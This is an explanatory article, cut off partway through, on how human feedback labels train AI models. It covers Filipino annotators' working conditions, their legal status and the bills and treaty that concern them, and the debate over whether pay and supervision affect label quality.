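# Philippine data annotation work and the quality of human feedback used to train AI

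## How people's judgments are used to train AI models

Data annotation is the work of labelling, ranking or checking material so that a computer program can learn from it. AI companies buy a lot of it, because a chatbot's tone, usefulness and refusals depend partly on people's judgments about which answers are better and which are harmful. Annotators are also called labelers, raters or taskers. Some work in the Philippines, either for outsourcing firms, which do work for other companies, or through crowd platforms, which are websites that give small tasks to freelancers. People disagree about how much annotators' pay, deadlines, supervision and cultural background affect the finished model, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how labels are used in training.

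### From one choice to a trained model

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), an untuned model from Meta was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. A fine-tuned model gave only the name and the dates in office.

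Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Feedback training is fine-tuning that uses people's judgments of a model's answers, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used an influential early version to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a survey, and 22%, or about four people, gave their nationality as Filipino. The survey doesn't show who labels data for today's models, but it does show that Filipino annotators worked on the project that later feedback training followed.

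Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float?" Answer A has four tidy paragraphs, but one wrongly says that air bubbles trapped in the ice make it float. Answer B correctly explains in two sentences that water expands as it freezes, so ice weighs less than the same volume of water. An annotator reads both and picks A, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

Many labelling screens ask for more than a choice between two answers, such as a rating on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert notes that companies commonly reduce these ratings to A or B before training, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Nine ranked answers make 36 pairs, so one person's mood or misreading on one prompt could affect dozens of labels.

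The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. Its input is a prompt with an answer, and its output is a single number, the score. Only differences between scores matter. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns a difference into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. The formula can also be used to calculate the score gap from annotators' choices. For example, if 72% choose A, then rA − rB is ln(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94.

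Training finds that gap by minimizing a penalty. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave the annotator's choice. With 72 labels for A and 28 for B, the penalty averages 0.693 per label at a gap of zero, 0.687 at a gap of 2, and 0.593 at a gap of 0.94, which is the lowest possible average. The air-bubble answer therefore gets the higher score, whether or not anyone at the company believed it.

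Hardly any real pair of answers gets a hundred labels. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, to save money. The reward model has to generalise across thousands of prompts, and any feature that the chosen answers tend to share, such as length, can raise scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the method assumes some underlying reward function governs people's feedback. A 72–28 split produces the same gap of 0.94 whether everyone mildly prefers A or two groups want different things.

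The last step does not involve annotators. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the contractors' choices on an earlier set of about 33,000 prompts shaped answers to questions they had never seen. Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

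Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Lambert writes that by 2026 RLHF is one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Preference labels are now used mainly for style and qualities that are hard to quantify. Companies still buy human labels, which cost a dollar or more each and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while AI feedback, in which a model produces the label, costs less than a cent. The buyer and a vendor agree on detailed written instructions, and the vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches, typically for about six weeks. The buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

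### Safety labels

A safety label records a person's judgment of whether a text or image is harmful or acceptable under given rules. It is usually a yes or no about one item, often with a category attached. OpenAI's contractors ticked boxes to show whether each answer contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, or gave harmful advice. The researchers had started with a single broader question, whether the answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped it because it required too much guesswork about how someone might later use the text.

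Developers can use safety labels in training much as they use preference labels. A model learns to predict the annotator's verdict, and its prediction becomes part of the reward. The wording of the question annotators are asked varies. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites a DeepMind project that asked them whether an answer broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice".

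The other use is in filters, which are separate models that check the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, or the answer before the user gets it. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard sorts both prompts and answers into safe and unsafe and names the category of harm. The dataset in *Aegis2.0* (2025) came with labels for whole dialogues, but a filter has to judge single answers, and a polite refusal is a safe answer even in an unsafe dialogue. The developers took the missing labels for answers from a majority vote of three language models.

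Better human labels can improve a filter, though the one measured gain is modest. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected new human judgments on borderline prompts that a strong filter had misclassified. Swapping these in for the existing labels on the same prompts raised the trained filter's F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful items the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

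Some safety work now needs fewer labels. OpenAI's main reasoning models learn written safety policies directly, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies content using whatever policy a developer supplies. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better.

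### Agreement rate and kappa

Nobody can look up the true answer to "which reply is better?", so companies and researchers often check labels against each other. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators, or an annotator and a researcher, give the same label. The rate for InstructGPT's training contractors was 72.6%. This does not necessarily mean they were careless, since Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time.

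An agreement rate of 72% is easy to confuse with 72% of annotators choosing the same answer. If 72% of annotators choose A over B, two annotators picked at random will agree about 60% of the time (0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28).

Raw agreement also flatters. Two people flipping coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

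If annotators agree on 72% of balanced two-way choices, where chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.44. This means their agreement is 44% of the way from chance to perfect. By the convention in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. A low kappa may reflect hard material as much as poor work; for example, kappa was 0.55 for the borderline prompts in *Paved with True Intents*.

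Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other, and correcting for it can then lower the score sharply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. Those asked whether they personally found a post hateful agreed 73.9% of the time, close to the InstructGPT figure, but their kappa was only 0.20. (This was Fleiss' kappa, a variant for more than two annotators that follows the same logic.) These figures imply chance agreement of about 67%, roughly what results when four labels in five are the same. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

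### Three meanings of a good label

People who call a label "good" may mean that it matches the client's rules, other annotators' choices, or what the model's users want.

These standards give different results in the ice example. If the client's guidelines put truth ahead of thoroughness, the label for A matches the majority of annotators (72 in 100) but breaks the guidelines because of its error about air bubbles. Even "what users want" can be read two ways, since a pupil with homework due might well have picked A on the spot and regretted it when the teacher marked the work.

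Of Röttger and colleagues' other two groups, the one with detailed guidelines on hate speech agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The one with only a short definition agreed 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, which was no better than people giving their personal view. The detailed rules made annotators agree more with each other and presumably with the rules. But high agreement doesn't show whether the rules define hate speech the way the people who read the posts would.

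Clients also change their instructions. While collecting InstructGPT's training labels, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A label that favoured a helpful but harmful answer therefore went from correct to wrong with no change in the annotator's skill or effort.

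It is harder to measure how closely annotators' judgments match what users want. The contractors had not written the prompts and had to guess what each user wanted. To test whether the results carried over to other people, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of contractors and used them to predict the choices of a group left out. Accuracy was 69.6%, only slightly below the 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. But everyone in the test was a contractor on the same project, working from the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about the public's preferences.

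The meaning that should count depends on the annotators' role, which Coyne argues developers seldom make explicit. If annotators stand in for the designers, the company can fairly check their answers against its own and overrule them. If they supply evidence about a matter of fact, agreement among them is a reasonable check. If they represent the public's preferences or decide on the public's behalf, Coyne advises against both checks, since differences of opinion are part of what the company wants to collect. By its makers' account, InstructGPT falls in the first group. A 2022 Anthropic project instead let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

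Coyne also objects that an instruction to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment, so different annotators would apply different standards. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain the low agreement between annotators that is common in the field, which is plausible but still needs testing. If Coyne is right, an annotator who fails a test question (an item whose answer the client has already fixed) may have understood the text but misjudged whose opinion the client wanted.

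### Random and systematic error

Random errors have no consistent direction. An annotator who misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button is as likely to favour one answer as the other. Systematic errors lean the same way across annotators, such as when they share a habit of choosing the longer answer.

When a company combines labels from several annotators, random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic errors become more likely to decide the result. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better answer 72% of the time. A majority vote of three is then right about 81% of the time, and a vote of five about 86%. If length misleads the annotators, as with the ice question, so that each has a 72% chance of picking the worse answer, a vote of three is wrong about 81% of the time and a vote of five about 86%.

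*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) warns that annotators can agree and still share a bias, for instance by all reading the guidelines in a way their author never intended. Agreement figures cannot reveal such a bias. This includes kappa, which corrects only for agreement by chance.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies (expertise, carefulness, ideology) and temporary circumstances such as fatigue, distraction or a noisy room. It reports signs of all three in a dataset in which several people judged whether one sentence follows from another. These sources do not correspond neatly to random and systematic error. Annotators' stable leanings may cancel out if they are opposed, and fatigue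 can produce systematic error if tired people all fall back on the same shortcut. So knowing that an annotator was tired or underpaid is not enough to predict which kind of error will result.

Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", meaning it is hard to clean up but reliable once cleaned. This fits poorly with the same book's list of biases in such data, which includes preferences for long answers, certain formatting, flattery and answers that open well. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raise the opposite worry about length, that evaluators may prefer a short, simple answer to a scientifically adequate one. If the rule of thumb holds for the errors that bad working conditions cause, a company can largely correct them with more labels and better filtering. If those errors lean one way,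 additional labels will repeat them.

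## Filipino workers in the AI data industry

### Why the work came to the Philippines

The Philippines was already a major supplier of outsourced office work when AI companies began buying data labels in bulk. Western companies started moving call centres overseas in the late 1990s to save on wages, and about 15 years ago the Philippines overtook India as the largest call centre employer, according to Fortune's *Why hasn't AI boom displaced call center workers*. Filipino call centre workers earn from 15,000 to over 120,000 pesos a month, or roughly $243 to $1,948. Annotation businesses need much of what call centres already have, especially workers who read English well and are used to following a foreign client's script.

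Good jobs outside this industry are scarce. *Profiling Platform Workers in the Philippines* (Jandoc, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that agriculture's share of employment fell by more than 15 percentage points between 2001 and 2023. Factories took on almost none of the people who left, and most moved into shops, transport, restaurants and other low-productivity services. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper describe the typical online freelancer as young, urban, fairly well educated and good at English, often with experience in outsourcing. Freelancers turned to online work partly because of low wages, long commutes and the lack of jobs outside the big cities, and partly because they wanted flexible hours and better-paying foreign clients.

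Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells labelled data to AI developers, launched the crowd platform Remotasks in 2017 to build a global pool of cheap labour, according to the Pulitzer Center. People in the Philippines were already working on it that year, The Washington Post reported in *Today's WorldView* (2023). Workers did not need an office, and Liljas, in *How AI development fostered a digital 'sweatshop'*, describes one of them, 26-year-old Delmar, in a small, windowless room in a slum in the southern city of Cagayan de Oro.

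### Three ways in, and who the employer is

Some annotators are employees of an outsourcing firm, which sells their work to an AI company. The AI company is normally a client with no direct duties to them. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's labor supply chains fail workers* gives the example of Sama, an outsourcing firm whose employees do work for Meta. Philippine labour law covers people whom such firms employ in the Philippines. Regional boards set a minimum wage for private-sector workers, which rose in 14 regions in January 2025, and employees can challenge a dismissal, including a "constructive" one in which hostile treatment drives them out, as the law firm Paul Hastings explains. Employees are also entitled to paid leave, a 13th month's pay each year, and employer contributions to the public pension, health insurance and housing funds.

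Enforcement is patchy. About 1,210 inspectors checked 23,420 workplaces for minimum-wage compliance in the first seven months of 2023, or 22.9% of the country's small, medium and large enterprises, according to Rappler's *PH labor inspectors so far unable to monitor Filipinos* (2023). It can also be hard to tell from the paperwork what an employee does or for whom. A Tech Global Institute study of data workers across Asia, cited in Teerakowitkajorn's *AI Labor in Asia* (2025), found vague job titles such as "process executive", several layers of subcontractors, and nondisclosure agreements that keep workers quiet. According to Tech Policy Press, some contracts pass through subsidiaries in the Philippines or India, so a worker with a complaint may have to pursue it across borders.

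Freelancers on crowd platforms have a different legal status. Remotasks and Outlier, another Scale AI platform, treat annotators as independent contractors, and Outlier pays them per task. Under this classification, annotators have no employer in labour law. Jandoc and colleagues note that it excludes most Filipino platform workers from the minimum wage, paid leave and employer contributions. They can join the public pension system as self-employed members, but few do, because of the cost and because many don't know they can. If the contractor classification is legally valid, a platform could therefore pay less than the minimum wage without breaking wage law. Remotasks workers told the Post that the platform often paid less than the minimum.

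The labour department's only widely reported response did not address whether Filipino data annotators are employees or contractors. At a budget hearing in September 2023, a congressman asked what the department was doing about Filipinos who worked for Scale AI. David Suarez, the representative presenting the department's budget, replied that inspectors had probably not reached these workers because their employers were foreign. That may well explain the lack of inspections, but Suarez assumed that the workers had an employer, which they would not have as contractors.

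The remaining route is a contract with a particular client, arranged through a hiring site. OpenAI found some of its InstructGPT contractors this way, on Upwork. More recently, a Built In listing for an *AI Prompt Search Rater*, which closed in April 2026, offered freelancers in Manila $9 an hour to rate AI-generated content in Filipino for at least ten hours a week. These contractors are often paid by the hour, which removes some of the uncertainty of payment per task, but they too are self-employed and lack the same protections. Their main safeguard is the contract, and Jandoc and colleagues report that many gig and freelance workers have nothing in writing. It can also be unclear who the other party is. OpenTrain, which advertises AI training jobs to people in the Philippines, calls itself the hiring organisation but may place successful applicants with the client or refer them to it.

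A contract's wording does not always settle a worker's status. Progressive International's *Workers win illegal dismissal case vs Lazada, manpower agencies* (2026) reports that the National Labor Relations Commission, a labour tribunal, ruled for workers in two cases involving the online shopping company Lazada and its manpower agencies. In one, the tribunal found "labor-only contracting", a prohibited arrangement in which an agency does little more than supply workers, and made the companies jointly liable for back wages and other pay. In the other, it rejected the claim that the workers were seasonal and found that they were regular employees because they had been hired repeatedly since 2024 for regular work. Neither case concerned data work. An annotator with years on one platform could try a similar argument, but would first have to bring a foreign company before a Philippine tribunal.

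### How many people do this work

Nobody knows how many Filipinos do data annotation work, and most of the figures in circulation measure something else. The most popular figure, "more than two million", is an informal government estimate of all Filipino crowdworkers. Outsource Accelerator's *Outsourced Filipino AI workers exploited in 'digital sweatshops'* took it from the Post and presents it as the number of Filipinos doing crowdwork to feed data to AI models. The national outsourcing total in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) is better documented, but it covers the whole outsourcing industry, which includes many kinds of work besides annotation.

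| Figure | Whom it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million (2025) | Everyone in the outsourcing industry, which earned $40 billion that year | The Straits Times |
| More than 2 million (2023) | All crowdwork, by informal government estimate | Outsource Accelerator, from the Post |
| Nearly 4.1 million (2025) | Anyone who used an online platform for paid work in the past two years, including drivers | Jandoc and colleagues |
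| 398,648 (2022) | "Web-based crowd workers" | ASEAN Secretariat, cited by Jandoc and colleagues |
| 250,000 to 1.5 million (2018) | Online freelancers | Ofreneo, cited by Jandoc and colleagues |
| At least 10,000 (2023) | People in the Philippines working on Remotasks | Rappler, from the Post |

The outsourcing industry's 1.9 million employees include its staff annotators, so that figure is an upper limit on their number. But 1.68 million of those employees work in contact centres and business process management, a category that could include many annotators or very few.

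The largest estimate comes from the best survey, a questionnaire attached to the national Labor Force Survey in March 2025 and used by Jandoc and colleagues. In it, 8.2% of workers said they had used an online platform for paid work. About 52% of these did digital work from home, or roughly 2.1 million people. This figure is close to the informal estimate but does not confirm it, because home-based digital work also includes virtual assistants, tutors and designers, and the survey does not count annotators separately. The definition of platform work also looks broad, since 12% of the platform workers were in education and 5% in public administration.

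Only the Remotasks figure is about AI data work specifically. It comes from former employees, covers one platform and is a minimum. At the time, Remotasks advertised more than 240,000 workers worldwide, and Scale AI's chief executive declined to confirm how many people labelled data for the company.

*PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reports that the economist Alexis Antoniades called for employment surveys to ask what tasks people do as well as whether they have a job. He was speaking in October 2026 at a forum organised by the labour department's research institute and a government think tank. A question about tasks could identify freelance annotators, and also a "process executive" at an outsourcing firm, who is otherwise counted only in the industry total.

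AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which the owner of an American or European account on an AI training platform hires someone in a poorer country to do the tasks, and the two split the pay. A platform's records may therefore put an annotator in the wrong country. This could distort counts of Filipino annotators, and any comparison of Filipino and American annotators based on account details could put people in the wrong group.

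### What the workers do

The best-documented task is labelling images and video. Filipino workers on Remotasks labelled pictures and identified objects in video. The Post mentions them distinguishing pedestrians from other things in a scene, which a driverless car needs to do. Mistakes in this work are comparatively easy to recognise because a second person can look at the same frame and see that the box around a cyclist is in the wrong place.

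De Pacina (2023), in *Multi-billion-dollar SF start-up Scale AI accused of exploiting Filipino workers*, adds text editing to the list. This task is closer to chatbot training, since a model can learn to imitate an edited passage. But "editing text" can mean anything from correcting spelling to rewriting a model's answer, and published descriptions are seldom more specific.

Content moderation has a longer history in the country. Moderators decide whether posts on a social network break its rules, and the harm to them is well documented. The study behind Teerakowitkajorn's essay quotes workers in Manila who reported nightmares, emotional breakdowns and suicide attempts. Moderators' decisions become safety labels for AI only if the platform or its supplier uses them to train a model, and moderators may have no way of finding out whether this happens. *A civil society map of AI risks in the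 Philippines* (2026) reports an unconfirmed worry among moderators at a major platform that the company was using their decisions to train systems that would replace them. They raised it at workshops held by the Foundation for Media Alternatives, a Philippine civil society group.

There is little evidence about Filipino workers ranking chatbot answers. The strongest is OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors, which included a handful of Filipinos. Most of the rest comes from job advertisements. An undated Remotasks advertisement, *Video Content Description Specialist Expertise Sought for AI Training*, recruits in Manila for Outlier, and the duties include judging whether text written by AI models is factual and relevant. In 2026 OpenTrain advertised AI evaluation work in Tagalog and English. It also listed a job labelling chatbot answers for safety at $15 to $40 an hour as open to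 people in the Philippines, although that job required Arabic. These advertisements are good evidence of demand for Filipino annotators, but they don't show who got the work or how many labels those workers produced.

First-hand accounts of comparing AI models' answers tend to come from outside the Philippines. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker in India who compared two models' answers to the same prompt for about five hours a day, and whose account was then suspended without payment. A Filipino on the same platform may well have had the same interface and terms, but that is an inference. Reporting on Filipino annotators' conditions is largely about people who drew boxes around objects in images, and haste might affect that work quite differently from how it affects a choice between two answers.

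### Remotasks, its rivals and the turn to specialists

It is unclear whether Remotasks still operates in the Philippines. Gold reported in Computerworld in 2024 that Scale AI had cut off Remotasks workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan that March, but did not list the Philippines. aigigjobs' *Scale AI*, a page on an anonymous job site, says that Remotasks has "largely migrated" to Outlier, yet still tells readers to sign up at the Remotasks address. The Manila advertisement, which carries the Remotasks name but recruits for Outlier, is also consistent with a migration. The evidence is poor, but a gradual handover to Outlier seems likelier than Remotasks either closing outright or continuing as before.

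It is just as hard to say which other companies do feedback work in the Philippines. TaskUs, Telus Digital, Appen and Invisible Technologies all sell data services to AI developers, and Appen has a site in Cavite, south of Manila. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, names Appen, Telus, Remotasks, Sama and Teleperformance among the companies that technology firms use for data work worldwide, but this does not show what any of them does in the Philippines. A company might run a call center and rank chatbot answers there, or send all its ranking work to another country. Clients have little reason to publish these details, and workers who have signed nondisclosure agreements cannot share them.

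Sometimes the workers themselves may not know whose model their labels train. According to aitrainer.work, an anonymous guide for freelancers, a large feedback project ran on Outlier, Telus, RWS, Mercor and CrowdGen at the same time until late 2025, and people on different platforms often did the same tasks without realising it. If this is right, it is hard to tell from the platform's name whose model a label went into.

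The same project was for generalists, people with no special training who wrote prompts and rated conversations. Its end is one of several signs that demand has moved towards specialists. Aigigjobs advises that basic tasks pay poorly and that freelancers need to qualify in fields such as coding or science to earn a decent rate. Another sign is OpenTrain's 2026 listings, which include a business analyst who works in Tagalog, and a team leader for Filipino-language projects at up to $25 an hour.

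Scale AI's layoffs are weaker evidence of a shift towards specialised workers than they might appear. In July 2025 the company cut about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and 500 contractors. *Scale AI Layoff*, a post on the personal blog jitendra.co, attributes the cuts to a turn towards specialised expertise in fields such as medicine. However, Jackson (2025), in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, points out that Scale AI had reportedly been losing customers since Meta invested in it the month before, which would reduce its need for workers regardless of their qualifications.

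No published figures seem to track Filipino annotators' work or earnings through this change, so its effect on them is unclear. It may have helped some and hurt others. Nearly 70% of the platform workers in Jandoc and colleagues' survey had some higher education, compared with 31.5% of all workers, and many were in jobs below their skills. They presumably include nurses and accountants who could pass a specialist test. Speaking Filipino is also a specialist skill, because developers who want a model to speak it well need Filipino speakers to judge the output. Annotators who have no degree and have only labelled street scenes have much less to offer the new buyers.

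The wider outsourcing industry is heading in a similar direction. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reports that the industry's trade association has shifted its strategy from adding jobs to building AI skills and taking on higher-value work. The association has also cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to 2.14 million at best. In The Straits Times, the economist J.C. Punongbayan interprets the cut partly as a correction of an over-ambitious target, since the industry's employment still grew by 3.7% in 2025. These numbers don't prove that AI has put annotators out of work.

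### Bills, and a treaty

The Philippine House of Representatives passed a Freelance Workers Protection Act in February 2023 and sent it to the Senate (Senate of the Philippines, *House Bill No. 6718*, 2022). It did not become law, and members filed a bill with the same title, House Bill 1988, in the next Congress. In July 2026 the new bill's sponsors were still asking colleagues to make it a priority (Quismorio, *This landmark global pact marks perfect time to pass gig workers' protection*, 2026).

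The bill's terms, set out in Manila Bulletin's *'Para sa millennials, Gen Z'* (2026), would suit some annotators much better than others. Clients would have to sign a written contract, pay at least 30% up front and pay the rest within 15 days of the agreed date, with fines of 50,000 to 500,000 pesos for each offence. This would help a contractor on a three-month rating project a good deal, but a 30% deposit makes little sense for someone doing hundreds of tasks worth a few cents each. Only freelancers who have to be at a workplace or in the field would get extra pay for night work, so a person rating answers at home overnight for a client in California would get none. The sponsors' examples of freelancing are virtual assistance, creative services and digital marketing.

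Separate bills cover platforms. Senator Risa Hontiveros introduced the first POWERR bill in 2022, and it went to committee (Senate of the Philippines, *Senate Bill No. 1373*, 2022). Chel Diokno's later House version, House Bill 6572, would give platform workers overtime and holiday pay, social insurance and the right to form unions, and would make platforms explain how their automated systems monitor people and reach decisions. A union leader quoted in BusinessWorld's *Labor backs bill outlining gig-worker protections* (2025) said the bill addresses the root of the problem by offering regular employee status, with an option to remain an independent contractor. That option could be a large loophole, because a platform that prefers contractors can give tasks only to people who choose it.

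Proposals that address AI directly mostly protect employees. House members are merging seven AI bills into one, and a July 2026 draft would have required 60 days' notice and retraining before AI displaced a worker. In the Senate, Erwin Tulfo has proposed six months' notice and higher separation pay (Newsbytes.PH, *Tulfo seeks six-month notice, reskilling before AI-related layoffs*, 2026). Both proposals could benefit staff at an outsourcing firm, but they do not treat a freelancer who stops receiving tasks as laid off.

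The main development of 2026 was an international treaty. On June 12 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted Convention 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) calls the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention* (Ecaldre, 2026) reports that the convention explicitly covers data labelers and content moderators, and would let workers contest automated decisions that affect their livelihood, such as account closures. The Philippines helped shape the convention through an undersecretary of its labour department, who chaired the committee on platform work in 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines cleared from global labor review as it leads platform economy standards* (2025).

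The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Within days of the vote, a network of Filipino outsourcing workers and the country's largest union alliance were both pressing the government to ratify it, as Ecaldre and The Manila Times (2026) report. Ratification would still leave the Philippines to decide the hardest question, which is whether platform workers are employees or contractors. The convention takes no position on this, according to the law firm Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*.

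## Four views of how working conditions affect labels

Contracts, wages and treaties matter to Filipino annotators whether or not they affect AI models. People disagree about whether they do affect the models, and most of the arguments fall into four views. The people who hold these views often have different kinds of work in mind, from drawing boxes around cyclists to ranking chatbot answers, and most developed their arguments outside the Philippines.

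### Poor conditions make poor labels

Labour researchers and organisers focus on incentives, and argue that the same annotators would produce better labels with better pay, more time and some security. Someone on a piece rate (payment per accepted task) earns more by finishing sooner, so reading carefully lowers their income, and the lower the rate, the harder that loss is to bear. Anyone who can lose an account overnight also has good reason not to query a confusing instruction.

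*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, argues that when workers have little control over their work, they produce less and the resulting AI systems become riskier. In its survey of 160 workers, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey circulated partly through worker networks, so that figure may be somewhat high.

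Critics also object that platforms make workers bear the cost of quality control. In *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) reports from interviews with ten workers in China and Australia that Chinese platforms often pay only after the work has passed a check. This gives the client checked labels but leaves the worker to absorb the cost of each rejection. Rejections often result from unclear instructions, according to *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021). Unpaid time between tasks also lowers earnings. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an American crowd platform, in which counting workers' unpaid labour lowered the median hourly wage from $3.76 to $2.83.

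Low pay can also lower label quality through turnover, even when annotators are careful. Companies want to keep experienced annotators, who work faster and need less instruction, but Yang found that many leave because the pay is poor. When they go, the company loses some knowledge of the client's rules. Some companies have responded to this turnover by recruiting people with few other options, for instance through local government schemes for disabled people.

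In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) argue instead that poverty makes annotators obedient. They draw on 210 sets of task instructions and 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing firm in Argentina. In their account, workers follow instructions they disagree with because they risk being dropped by the client, and what a platform calls accuracy is really compliance with the client's view. One client's labels for road scenes had no category for people sleeping or lying in the street, an omission that Miceli and Posada note could be fatal. Annotators who risk a ban for asking questions are unlikely to point out such an omission.

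Hurried annotators would probably make many random errors and disagree often, while obedient annotators would agree closely and all leave out the man in the road. A company that tracked only the agreement rate would notice the problem with the hurried annotators but take the obedient annotators' agreement as a good sign.

### Quality depends on process

Vendors and some developers reply that no workforce is careful all the time, so good data has to come from the system around the annotators. The client tests applicants, writes clear instructions, has reviewers check the work, and collects several labels for difficult items. If annotators' mistakes are independent, most cancel out. A company can then use a large, varied group of part-time workers, many of whom want flexible hours.

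Much of this is ordinary practice. OpenAI gave prospective InstructGPT contractors a screening test. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI (DCAI)* (2022) suggests that engineers agree on a "codebook" with annotators or label some of the data themselves, because annotators who interpret a task differently produce inconsistent data. "We have metrics for everything," a team leader at an Argentine firm told Miceli and Posada. The firm gave each team a leader and several reviewers, ran a separate quality department, and used its performance figures as a selling point.

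Scale AI, the vendor that drew most attention in the Philippines, has defended itself mainly on other grounds, such as pay and flexibility. *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), a statement dated September 7, came out shortly after The Washington Post's investigation of Remotasks in the country. It describes Remotasks as flexible gig work that most people do part-time or to supplement their main income. The company says that its economists analyse pay every quarter, taking account of local rent, healthcare and transport costs, and that it works with the Global Living Wage Coalition. In its anonymous survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers worldwide, nearly 75% rated their satisfaction at four or five out of five, and over 80% rated the flexibility that highly. Workers with a problem can turn to round-the-clock support teams, moderated discussion channels or a hotline for anonymous reports. Scale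 AI has since told the news agency AFP (2025) that it makes its pay bands clear and that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates.

In its 2023 statement, the company defends the jobs and hardly mentions the labels, with quality assurance appearing only once, in a list of things that staff and contractors do. The survey has no separate result for the Philippines, and it probably missed people whose accounts the platform had closed. Working with a living-wage group also doesn't commit the company to paying a living wage. Its later claim about minimum wages is hard to reconcile with what Filipino workers told the Post, unless pay rose in the meantime or the company counts only the time it expects a task to take, while workers count every hour at the screen.

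Organizations with less to gain also support the claim about flexibility. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which both criticize the industry, found that workers value remote jobs with flexible hours. Some had illnesses or caring duties that ruled out a conventional workplace. A World Bank document says microwork (small online tasks) can fill gaps in income and teach digital skills. Moving all the work to full-time office staff would therefore shut out some people who want it, though none of this shows that the labels are good.

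### Disagreement carries information

Researchers including Lora Aroyo, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Aida Davani and Hannah Rose Kirk object to treating all disagreement as error. Some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, have no answer that an expert could look up, and people answer them differently because their lives and communities differ. Developers can therefore use disagreement among annotators to learn something about how users will react, but they lose that information when they reduce the labels to one answer.

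Suppose a chatbot replies in Filipino to an elderly user and leaves out "po", a word that marks respect. Three of five annotators find the reply acceptable and two find it rude. A majority vote records it as acceptable, so the reward model learns nothing from the other two, who may understand better how the user would feel.

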